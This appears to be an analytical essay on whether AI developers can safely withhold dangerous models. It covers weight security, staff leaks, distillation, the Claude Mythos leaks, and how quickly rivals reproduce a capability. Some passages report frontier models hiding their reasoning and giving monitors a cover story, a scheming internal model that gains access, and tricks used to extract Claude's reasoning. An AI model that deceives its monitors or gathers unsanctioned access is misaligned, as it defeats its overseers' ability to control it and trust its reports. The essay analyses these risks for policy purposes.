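# Withholding a Dangerous AI Capability as a Safety Strategy

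## What it means to withhold an AI capability

Withholding an AI capability means building a system that can do something dangerous and then keeping it from other people. The developer may decline to release the system, hide it, or destroy it. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for most of 2019, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws, only to chosen partners. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts both decisions. In the years between, the industry mostly responded to the same worry by testing models, adding safeguards, and releasing them.

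### What a developer can hold back

A trained AI model is a set of files, the most important of which hold the weights, the numbers that a computer repeatedly adjusts as the model learns from examples. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, treats the weights as the part most worth guarding because they contain the results of all the expensive data, computing power and improvements in technique used to make them. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for training, but also needs the architecture (the layout of the model before training starts) and enough computing power. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

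A model that anyone may download can still be too expensive for most people to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model. Even a reduced-precision version needs at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of the servers.

The code that trains and runs the model, the training data, and the staff's know-how are harder to secure than the weights. RAND points out that the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and that many employees need to know it. Much of the training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

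A developer can withhold five things: the fact that the system exists, its test results, the method of making it, the weights, and the use of it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes an extreme case where only a select group inside the company knows that a fully trained system exists. Most closed systems are less hidden. Google announced its image generator Imagen while keeping it closed, and Anthropic published a 244-page account of Mythos Preview along with its decision to restrict the model. The method includes the technical paper, the training code, the settings and the logs of the training run, which all help other groups build the same system. Solaiman notes that developers withhold these for commercial reasons as well as for fear of misuse. Outsiders often can't tell which reason applies.

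Shevlane (2022) observes in *Structured Access* that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A company can let people use a model while keeping its weights private. Releasing only part of the information works badly. For example, because DialoGPT's replies were often offensive, Microsoft researchers published the chatbot without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had a fully working chatbot.

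For each of the five, the developer also decides when to release it and to whom. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) splits every release decision into content, timing and distribution.

### The scale from open weights to never training

Release is a matter of degree. The table follows the levels of access in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but merges the report's three kinds of access through a developer's servers into one row and adds a level at the closed end.

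| Position | What people outside the company get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Weights, data and code, to use as they like | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |
| Open weights | Weights to download, run and modify | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Structured access | Use through the developer's servers, under its rules | GPT-5 (OpenAI), Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Full non-release | Neither the weights nor the use | Flamingo (Google) |
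| Never trained | Nothing, because the system does not exist | Development limits of the kind OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in 2026 |

Structured access ranges from a chat window to an interface that lets customers retrain the model for their own purposes. In every case, the developer can watch what users do, refuse some requests and cut people off. Two other terms describe how access can change over time. In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller or restricted versions first and the full model later. A defender-first window is a period when chosen defenders have the model and the public does not.

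Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or uploaded elsewhere. Structured access is only partly reversible. The developer can end it at any time, but users keep the outputs they have collected, and a rival with enough of them can train a new model to copy the old one's abilities, a technique called distillation. Full non-release prevents this as long as no outsider sees the model's outputs.

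In the most extreme form of withholding, the developer never trains the system. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in a text. A system that was never trained cannot leak or do harm inside the company. But other developers may still build it, and nobody learns what it could have done.

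The developer alone usually chooses the position on this scale. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) builds on the same scale and on Shevlane's structured access, but proposes that regulators administer the levels of access.

### Shelved, used internally, or destroyed

Full non-release takes three forms, and they leave very different things behind.

A company that shelves a system keeps the weights but does not use them. Shelving only the release is a weaker step, because it does not by itself stop staff from using the model. For example, the business magazine Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring it up to the company's own safety standards.

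A company may also withhold a system from the public but use it internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development, when the system is not yet in operation. An internally deployed model does work such as writing the company's code or running experiments for the next model. It often has fewer safeguards than a public product, since its users are employees and the company controls the environment it runs in.

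Destruction, finally, means deleting the weights. This achieves less if the company keeps the data, the code and the staff, because it can then train the system again for the price of the computing power. Retraining would probably cost less than the original training, because the company now knows what works.

Every model spends some time unreleased between the end of training and its launch. Withholding a model most often means choosing to extend that period. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in use.

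### The debate of November 2026

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are now arguing over that decision. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report published by the news outlet Axios on 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. According to the report, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models (the most capable of their time) for internal use instead of releasing them to the public, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources said that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or giving human monitors a cover story.

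The sources are anonymous, and Inc. Russia adds that nobody can independently assess the threat while the models' characteristics remain undisclosed. The text supports only the claim that staff disagree about what to do, with some thinking the problems can be fixed and others wanting training to stop. This is weaker than the headline, which describes models too powerful ever to release. Still, the article shows that people inside these companies now discuss full non-release as an option for their main line of models.

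Some of the people Mills spoke to favour a middle course, in which companies keep frontier systems internal and outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, a summary of the Axios report, includes a warning from researchers that internal testing and use also carry risks. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

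### Which dangers non-release can reach

Whether the spokesperson is right depends on which of three dangers is at issue. The first is misuse by outsiders, such as using the system to break into computers or to help make a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, in which the system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. The third is concentration of power, in which whoever holds the best systems gains an advantage that nobody else can check.

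Withholding a system acts most directly on misuse by outsiders, who cannot misuse what they cannot reach. Loss of control, however, can occur without any release. Stix and colleagues describe a path to it that runs entirely inside a company. Staff unknowingly use a scheming system, one that covertly pursues its own goals, to automate AI research, and the system gains access and resources as it works. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open weights make worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence. They compare open with proprietary release, so their work does not settle what keeping a model wholly internal would do. One of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, also publishes open models itself. Still, the omission is consistent with the view that loss of control depends more on how people build and run a system than on who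 can download it.

Withholding an AI capability can worsen the concentration of power. Solaiman treats the tension between sharing power and limiting harm as central to every release decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

### Two meanings of "credible", and five conditions

Calling withholding a "credible" strategy can mean that it would leave the world less dangerous than release would, or that others can believe the developer is following it. A company could lock a system away but be unable to prove it, or it could let inspectors monitor the locked system while a competitor publishes an equivalent.

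A developer will find it hard to convince others that it is holding back, because a system used internally shows few outward signs. Kwon and Casper observe that regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which internal systems exist, what they can do, or how companies use them. Under Pachocki's proposal, a developer holds back only on the understanding that its rivals do the same, and this restraint may not last if nobody can verify it. His proposal does not yet specify who would do so.

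For withholding to work, five conditions have to hold together:

1. The secret holds. Nobody steals or leaks the weights, and the method does not spread in enough detail to spare another group most of the labour.
2. Others do not soon reproduce the work. Reproduction means that another group builds a system with the same capability by its own efforts, and the reproduction lag is the time between the first such system and the next one built elsewhere. Whittlestone and Ovadya give this as a reason for scepticism: where the motive is strong enough, another group is likely to develop the technology and release it anyway.
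3. The delay falls on attackers more than on defenders, or defenders use the time. Withholding a tool that finds software flaws also withholds it from the people who would repair them. Computer security has long practice in delaying disclosure while defenders prepare, and Whittlestone and Ovadya take it as their model of a delay that helps.
4. The holder causes no harm with the system. This covers harm that the company intends, harm by a rogue employee, and harm that the system does by itself.
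5. The decision lasts. A developer can reverse non-release on any day, and the people who made the choice may leave, run short of money or watch a competitor take their customers.

The second condition needs refinement, because an attacker needs only a substitute for the system, meaning any system, however obtained, that gives him the capability for his purpose. If a second company reproduces the model but also withholds it, he still has no substitute. He may also have a substitute when nobody has reproduced the original, if a weaker model that anyone can download is good enough for his purpose.

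The substitution rate is the chance per year that an actor without a substitute obtains one. If the rate stays constant, its inverse is the average waiting time, so a rate of one in four per year means an average wait of four years. Failures of the first, second and fifth conditions all raise this rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that in any year an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the model through theft, a 30% chance of getting an equivalent from another developer, and a 10% chance that the original developer changes its mind and releases the model. If the three are independent, the chance that the attacker still has nothing after a year is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 57%. The substitution rate is then about 43% and the average wait 2.3 years. Perfect security against theft would lengthen the wait only to 2.7 years, because the attacker is most likely to get an equivalent from another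 developer.

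## How a withheld system gets out

Theft is the most obvious way for a withheld system to get out, but there are at least five others. Staff leave and take the method with them, someone accidentally publishes a file, a partner or contractor shares access, competitors train on the model's outputs, and rivals draw conclusions from what the developer announces. A thief with the weights needs little more than chips to run them, while a rival who knows only that the model exists still has to build one.

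| Channel | What leaves | What the taker must still supply | Does full non-release close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The model itself | Chips to run it, and the architecture | No |
| Departing staff | The method | Chips, data, a team and a training run | No |
| Accidental publication | Usually documents | Nearly everything, unless the files include weights | No |
| Partners and contractors | Use of the model, or a copy of the weights | Nothing while access lasts; chips, if they hold a copy | For partners, yes; for contractors inside the company, no |
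| Distillation | Outputs, and through them some of the abilities | A model to train, and chips to train it | Yes, for outsiders |
| Inference from announcements | Knowledge that the thing is possible | Everything else | Only if the developer also hides the system's existence |

### Theft of the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, is the first systematic account of how someone might steal a model. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing existing passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a poorly guarded copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks, physical break-ins,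 tampering through suppliers, and bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods against real organisations. Some cost very little; a $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

A developer with strong defenses against one category of attack can still be breached through another, so RAND grades a developer's security as a whole. It assigns a level based on the most capable attacker the developer would probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and adds more.

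| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security, such as multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
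| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

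RAND extended its framework from weights to know-how in July 2026, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The report's only comment on what developers have achieved is that most frontier companies "might already be implementing" the lower levels' measures. This is a guess about the protection of know-how, and it gives no reason to think any company could keep its weights from a determined state.

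A company that has noticed no theft cannot conclude much from that. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

A model's weights can still be stolen if the company never releases it, but they are easier to guard. A commercial model has to stay online for its customers, and RAND did not think that standard methods could defend an internet-connected system against a capable state. A company that has shelved a model can keep the weights on a machine that isn't connected to any network. It loses much of that advantage if its own staff use the model every day.

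### Staff who know the method

An engineer who moves to a competitor without a copy of the model's weights can still remember how her team made them. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that forbid staff from joining a rival. Trade secret law still applies, but it is hard to police what people remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some valuable methods can be conveyed through a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. They list 44 ways such knowledge can escape. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of the method she needs for her work.

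A researcher who leaves the company can take what she knows to a new employer, though that employer must still supply the chips, the data and the training run. Withholding the system does not prevent this and could make it more likely, since researchers whose project has been shelved have a reason to continue it elsewhere.

The best-documented leak of a method from a guarded programme comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, worked from August 1944 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including its main dimensions. The bomb used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction started. Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, separately gave Soviet agents an account of the same method,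 so Soviet scientists could check one report against the other.

Neither man supplied any plutonium, so the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium itself. In August 1949 it exploded a close copy of the American bomb. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that espionage had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), put the saving at one to two years. The saving may have been smaller, because a shortage of uranium held the programme back regardless of what its physicists knew about the design. The physicists also had a design of their own, which they tested in 1951.

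These estimates are a fair guide to how much a departing researcher might help a rival, but they understate the value of stolen weights. Spies could not spare the Soviet Union the slow, expensive work of making plutonium. Training a model is the equivalent stage, and someone who steals the weights skips it. The case also shows that a leak can go unnoticed for years. Fuchs confessed only in January 1950, after the Soviet test, and the public did not learn of Hall's part until the 1990s.

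### Accidents and announcements

News of Claude Mythos leaked before Anthropic had decided what to call the model. Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable. Its web publishing software made every uploaded file public unless the user changed a setting, and Anthropic blamed human error. Most of the files were discarded images and logos, but one was a draft announcement of the new model. Anthropic closed off the files after Nolan's magazine, Fortune, alerted it.

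In the draft, Anthropic described a finished model that was larger than any in Opus, its top line, and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It planned to give early access to organisations that defend software. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) adds that Anthropic called the model Mythos in one version of the text and Capybara in another, and admitted in them that it was very expensive to run. Neither outlet reports any weights or training code among the files.

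Competitors therefore learned, less than two weeks before the official announcement, that the model existed and roughly what sort of model it was. A rival deciding how to spend its training budget would find it useful to know that a larger model had brought large gains in hacking skill. But the rival still had to do all the work, and Anthropic itself published far more about the model in April, so the episode was minor as a leak of capability. It is more worrying as evidence about security, because a company that considered a model dangerous failed to keep even its own announcement private. If the same kind of mistake exposed a storage folder full of weights, it could not be undone.

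A developer that announces a withheld system deliberately reveals that the system exists, as Anthropic did by accident. Keeping its existence secret would not reliably stop outsiders from learning of it, because they also notice silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred that there was an American bomb project because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from scientific journals.

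### Partners and contractors

By 2024, RAND had counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. The models were Meta's LLaMA and one made by the French company Mistral. Both leaks came from people who had the developer's permission to hold the weights. Meta had sent LLaMA to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week a copy was circulating online. An employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked the other model.

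Structured access keeps the weights on the developer's servers, but outsiders can still gain access to the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined this person's access with a guess about where the model was located, based on details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data.

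The public accounts all go back to Bloomberg. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claim. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and according to The Next Web it had no evidence that the group had got any further. The access is therefore fairly well supported, but the details rest on an anonymous source. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. Nobody claims that it obtained the weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the route.

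David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had official access, which he thought meant thousands of people had it. He concluded that China must already have breached the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily an amateur group had got in.

Not releasing a model at all removes the partners and most of those thousands. It might not have prevented this breach, because the person who helped the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. A company that keeps a model for internal use still hires contractors and rents computers.

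### Distillation

Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, so it doesn't require a break-in. The answers are more useful if they include the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is why developers try to hide that reasoning. A competitor needs a reasonably good model to start from, chips for the training, and enough accounts to ask the questions without attracting attention.

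Distillation attacks grew quickly in scale in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. By September, Anthropic had reported further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. One laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for making Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign.

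Anthropic competes with these companies and has long argued for restricting their supply of chips, so it has an interest in making the accusation. American security agencies support its general account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies also write that distillation shortens development significantly, though their summary gives no figure for the time saved.

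Anthropic's own research found that distillation from a frontier model can help another model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. If this is right, a developer cannot protect a dangerous ability just by having the model refuse questions about it.

Full non-release prevents outsiders from distilling a model, and even restricted access seems to have worked so far. Anthropic has observed no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. It does mention one case involving a "Fable or Mythos-class" model, but that could have been Fable, which is on general sale.

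Weaker restrictions are unlikely to hold. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Chinese customers access to Claude at discounts of as much as 70% to 90%. Sellers register accounts in bulk, forge identity documents, and recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Some then sell their customers' conversation records to AI companies. Uren thinks the US export controls on Mythos and Fable, which were lifted at the end of June, would probably have stopped distillation, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using the models.

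Withholding one model does not protect the others a company sells. The campaigns Anthropic described in September targeted its Opus models, which were on sale the whole time. According to Uren, Anthropic warned American lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach the hacking ability of Mythos Preview sooner. Distilling public models can thus speed up the reproduction of a withheld one, even if nothing about the withheld one leaks.

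### How many people should know

Most of these channels run through people, so the risk depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose that N people each leak at an average rate of h per year, independently of one another, and that the rate stays constant. The expected number of leaks in t years is N·h·t, and the chance of at least one is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−N·h·t)

If h is 0.1%, one person alone would keep the secret for a thousand years on average. The chance of a leak within one year is 3% with 30 people, 26% with 300, and 95% with 3,000, which is one reading of Lindner's "thousands". With 300 people, the chance rises to 45% within two years.

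The result depends heavily on the leak rate (h), which nobody knows. The physicist David Robert Grimes used a model of this kind in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (*PLoS ONE*, 2016). He estimated the leak rate from three secrets that came out, including the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. His lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a group of 300 people would have a 0.12% chance of leaking a secret within a year.

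Critics on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, objected that Grimes had estimated his rate only from secrets that got out. They also pointed to Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, whose thousands of staff kept their secret far longer than his model predicts. The original model also has a mathematical flaw. If the group shrinks over time, the calculated chance that the secret is already out can fall, which is impossible.

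Los Alamos suggests a much higher leak rate than Grimes's. Historians have identified four Soviet spies there: Fuchs, Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Four among a few thousand staff over about two years is very roughly 0.05% per person per year, half the assumed figure. A leading AI company probably resembles Los Alamos more than it resembles a typical conspiracy, because foreign governments and competitors want what its staff know. But one wartime case is not enough to establish the rate, and real leaks are not independent, since one bitter dispute inside a company could lead many people to leak at once.

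The formula implies that as few people as possible should be told. RAND's experts disagreed about how tightly to restrict access even to the weights alone. Some insisted on cutting the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND's partial answer is to let staff work with the model through an interface that makes copying difficult, which would limit the number who could steal it to a few while hundreds use it. Those hundreds would still know that the system exists and what it can do.

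When a company tells fewer people about a system, fewer can notice what is wrong with it. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each informed person has a 1% chance of spotting a particular serious flaw. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 95% with 300 people and 26% with 30. The drop is smaller if the company picks the 30 for their skill at finding flaws, but a company worried about leaks may be tempted to start with the people who built the system, who are the least likely to doubt it.

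General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only his own task. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, persuaded him to let the scientists there discuss the bomb as a whole, because they could not solve its problems otherwise. Two of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed information about the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

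The army kept to the stricter rule at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched its uranium. The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985) that staff were handling uranium dissolved in water without knowing that it can start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than dry uranium. Los Alamos sent him to explain the danger. He got permission to tell them the physics by warning that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety.

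## How soon others build the same thing

A developer that leaks nothing can still lose its lead, because a rival can build the same system without its help. AI companies tend to reach similar abilities at similar times because they build their systems in similar ways. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Most companies train on text from the public internet, and they buy or rent chips from the same few suppliers. They also follow similar plans, training a larger model on more data and then giving it practice on tasks whose results a computer can check.

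For example, when Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would restrict Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI was already finalizing a similar model, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Anthropic's draft announcement had leaked 12 days earlier, but OpenAI is very unlikely to have trained its model in that time.

A rival that is further behind learns from the announcement that at least one approach works, which gives it a reason to keep going after a failed attempt. Before anyone has succeeded, a company that spends $100 million on a new approach may find that it leads nowhere. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, describes a repeating pattern in which one laboratory jumps ahead, and others then identify its main advances, work out how it made them, and catch up.

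### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of internet text and announced it on 14 February 2019. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the trained model because it was worried about malicious uses. It published a paper on the method and a version with 124 million weights; the full model had about 1.5 billion. It released a version with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million in August.

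By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model, and several organisations had deliberately withheld their larger models. Hugging Face, a company that builds tools for language models, released a chatbot based on GPT-2 but decided not to release the large model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI did not release the largest versions of Grover, their own text generator. AI21 Labs, a startup, released only a version of its generator with 345 million weights. Nvidia had meanwhile trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2.

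Within six months, several groups could build what OpenAI was withholding, but the public still had no copy. OpenAI took this as a sign that coordination was difficult but possible. Coordination worked only as long as every group held back. If each of six groups has a 90% chance of holding back and they decide independently, the chance that all six do so is about 53%.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then published a full-size copy of GPT-2. Neither had worked on language models before. With colleagues, they explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they changed Grover's training code to match GPT-2's task and kept most of the settings. OpenAI had not released its training text, so the students rebuilt it from the description in the paper. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three upvotes, kept the English ones, and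 removed near-duplicates. They tried several times to get more details from OpenAI but failed. Google provided the cloud computing for the training, worth about $50,000.

The copy predicted text about as well as the original, with similar perplexity on most of the datasets the students tried. The two models were trained on somewhat different text; for example, the students dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens, while OpenAI kept some as short as 40. Similar perplexity also doesn't prove that readers would find the copy's writing equally convincing. But the students had shown that beginners with borrowed code could come close to reproducing the original. They defended publishing the model partly by arguing that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text.

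OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, nine months after announcing it. Other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that motivated people could replicate a language model even if its developer withheld it.

The last stage of the release probably made little difference to anyone who wanted to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible they found text from three sizes of GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the August version 6.72, and the May version 6.07. From August, a propagandist could therefore download a nearly equivalent model from OpenAI and had little need for the students' copy.

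### The Mythos forecast

On 7 April 2026, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's in six to 18 months. Sixteen days later, on 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, according to a table kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts according to Axios' *OpenAI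 isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos Preview on some shorter hacking exercises.

Those results suggest the forecast had failed within a month, but 10 attempts are too few to rank models this close together. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so scores of two and three successes are practically the same. The simulated network also has no staff or software fighting off the attack, and setting off alarms doesn't count against the model. Two models that do equally well in the simulation could perform very differently against a company that defends itself.

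AISI also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about 15 hacking tests into a single index. GPT-5.5 scored very close to an early version of Mythos Preview, but clearly below the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Some of the first comparisons had used the early version, and others tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Epoch estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the industry's trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

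A company on the trend would therefore match the April version around November 2026, seven months after the announcement. A company already ahead of the trend, as OpenAI was, would get there sooner. Graham's lower estimate of six months looks reasonable for a model equal to Mythos Preview, but it was far too long for one nearly as good. His upper estimate of 18 months looks too long in either case.

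The sixteen-day gap is also measured between two public dates. Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview internally before April, and OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it. The true lag depends on when each company first had a working system, which neither has made public.

GPT-5.5 did not immediately give attackers a substitute for Mythos Preview either. Axios notes that OpenAI put strict limits on the public version and gave versions with looser limits only to defenders it had vetted. An attacker would have had to bypass the strict limits or pose as a defender.

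### What small public models could already do

Attackers may not need a model as capable as Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argues that small, cheap models could already do much of what Anthropic had presented as new. Fort works for Aisle, a company whose software finds and repairs security flaws.

Fort gave eight models a piece of code from the operating system FreeBSD in which Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw. All eight detected the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. He also tested models on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One small open-weight model worked out the whole chain of errors behind it, while another rated the code robust. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier cited Aisle's result when he wrote that there was no reason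 to believe Mythos Preview was unique.

The main objection is that Fort showed the models where to look. Mythos Preview had to find the flawed code in an entire operating system, whereas Fort's models received only the relevant function and some explanation of what it did. Fort acknowledges this, and assumes that a well-designed search program would narrow the code down before the model's task begins.

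A model searching a whole program also has to recognise code that has no flaw. After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of Fort's models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in code where it had been fixed. Fort then gave six models the repaired function three times each, and they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time on both the flawed and the repaired versions. This is a hard test because the two versions look much alike, but even a much lower error rate would be a problem. If a program has 10,000 sound functions, a model that wrongly flags 10% of them produces about 1,000 false alarms.

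An attacker can weed out false alarms by trying to turn each reported flaw into a working attack. Small models are weaker at this step. To exploit the FreeBSD flaw, Mythos Preview had to deliver more code than would fit in a single request, so it split the attack across 15. None of Fort's models suggested this. Several suggested other workarounds, but Fort did not test them.

Aisle has an interest in the argument because it sells a system that can run on many models, and it would benefit if customers thought the choice of model mattered little. Epoch AI, which has no such product, reached a partly similar view. It judged that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the clear advance in Mythos Preview was in building exploits. So partial substitutes for finding flaws existed before Anthropic withheld anything, but no publicly available model was comparable at producing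 finished attacks.

### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model as good as the withheld one is the most complete substitute, because no company can monitor its users or cut them off. Several organisations have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives a general figure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the first public figures for hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more recent hacking estimate.

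| Measurement | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | 4 months | General ability, in a combined score from many tests |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | 4 to 5 months | Success on 70 separate hacking tasks |
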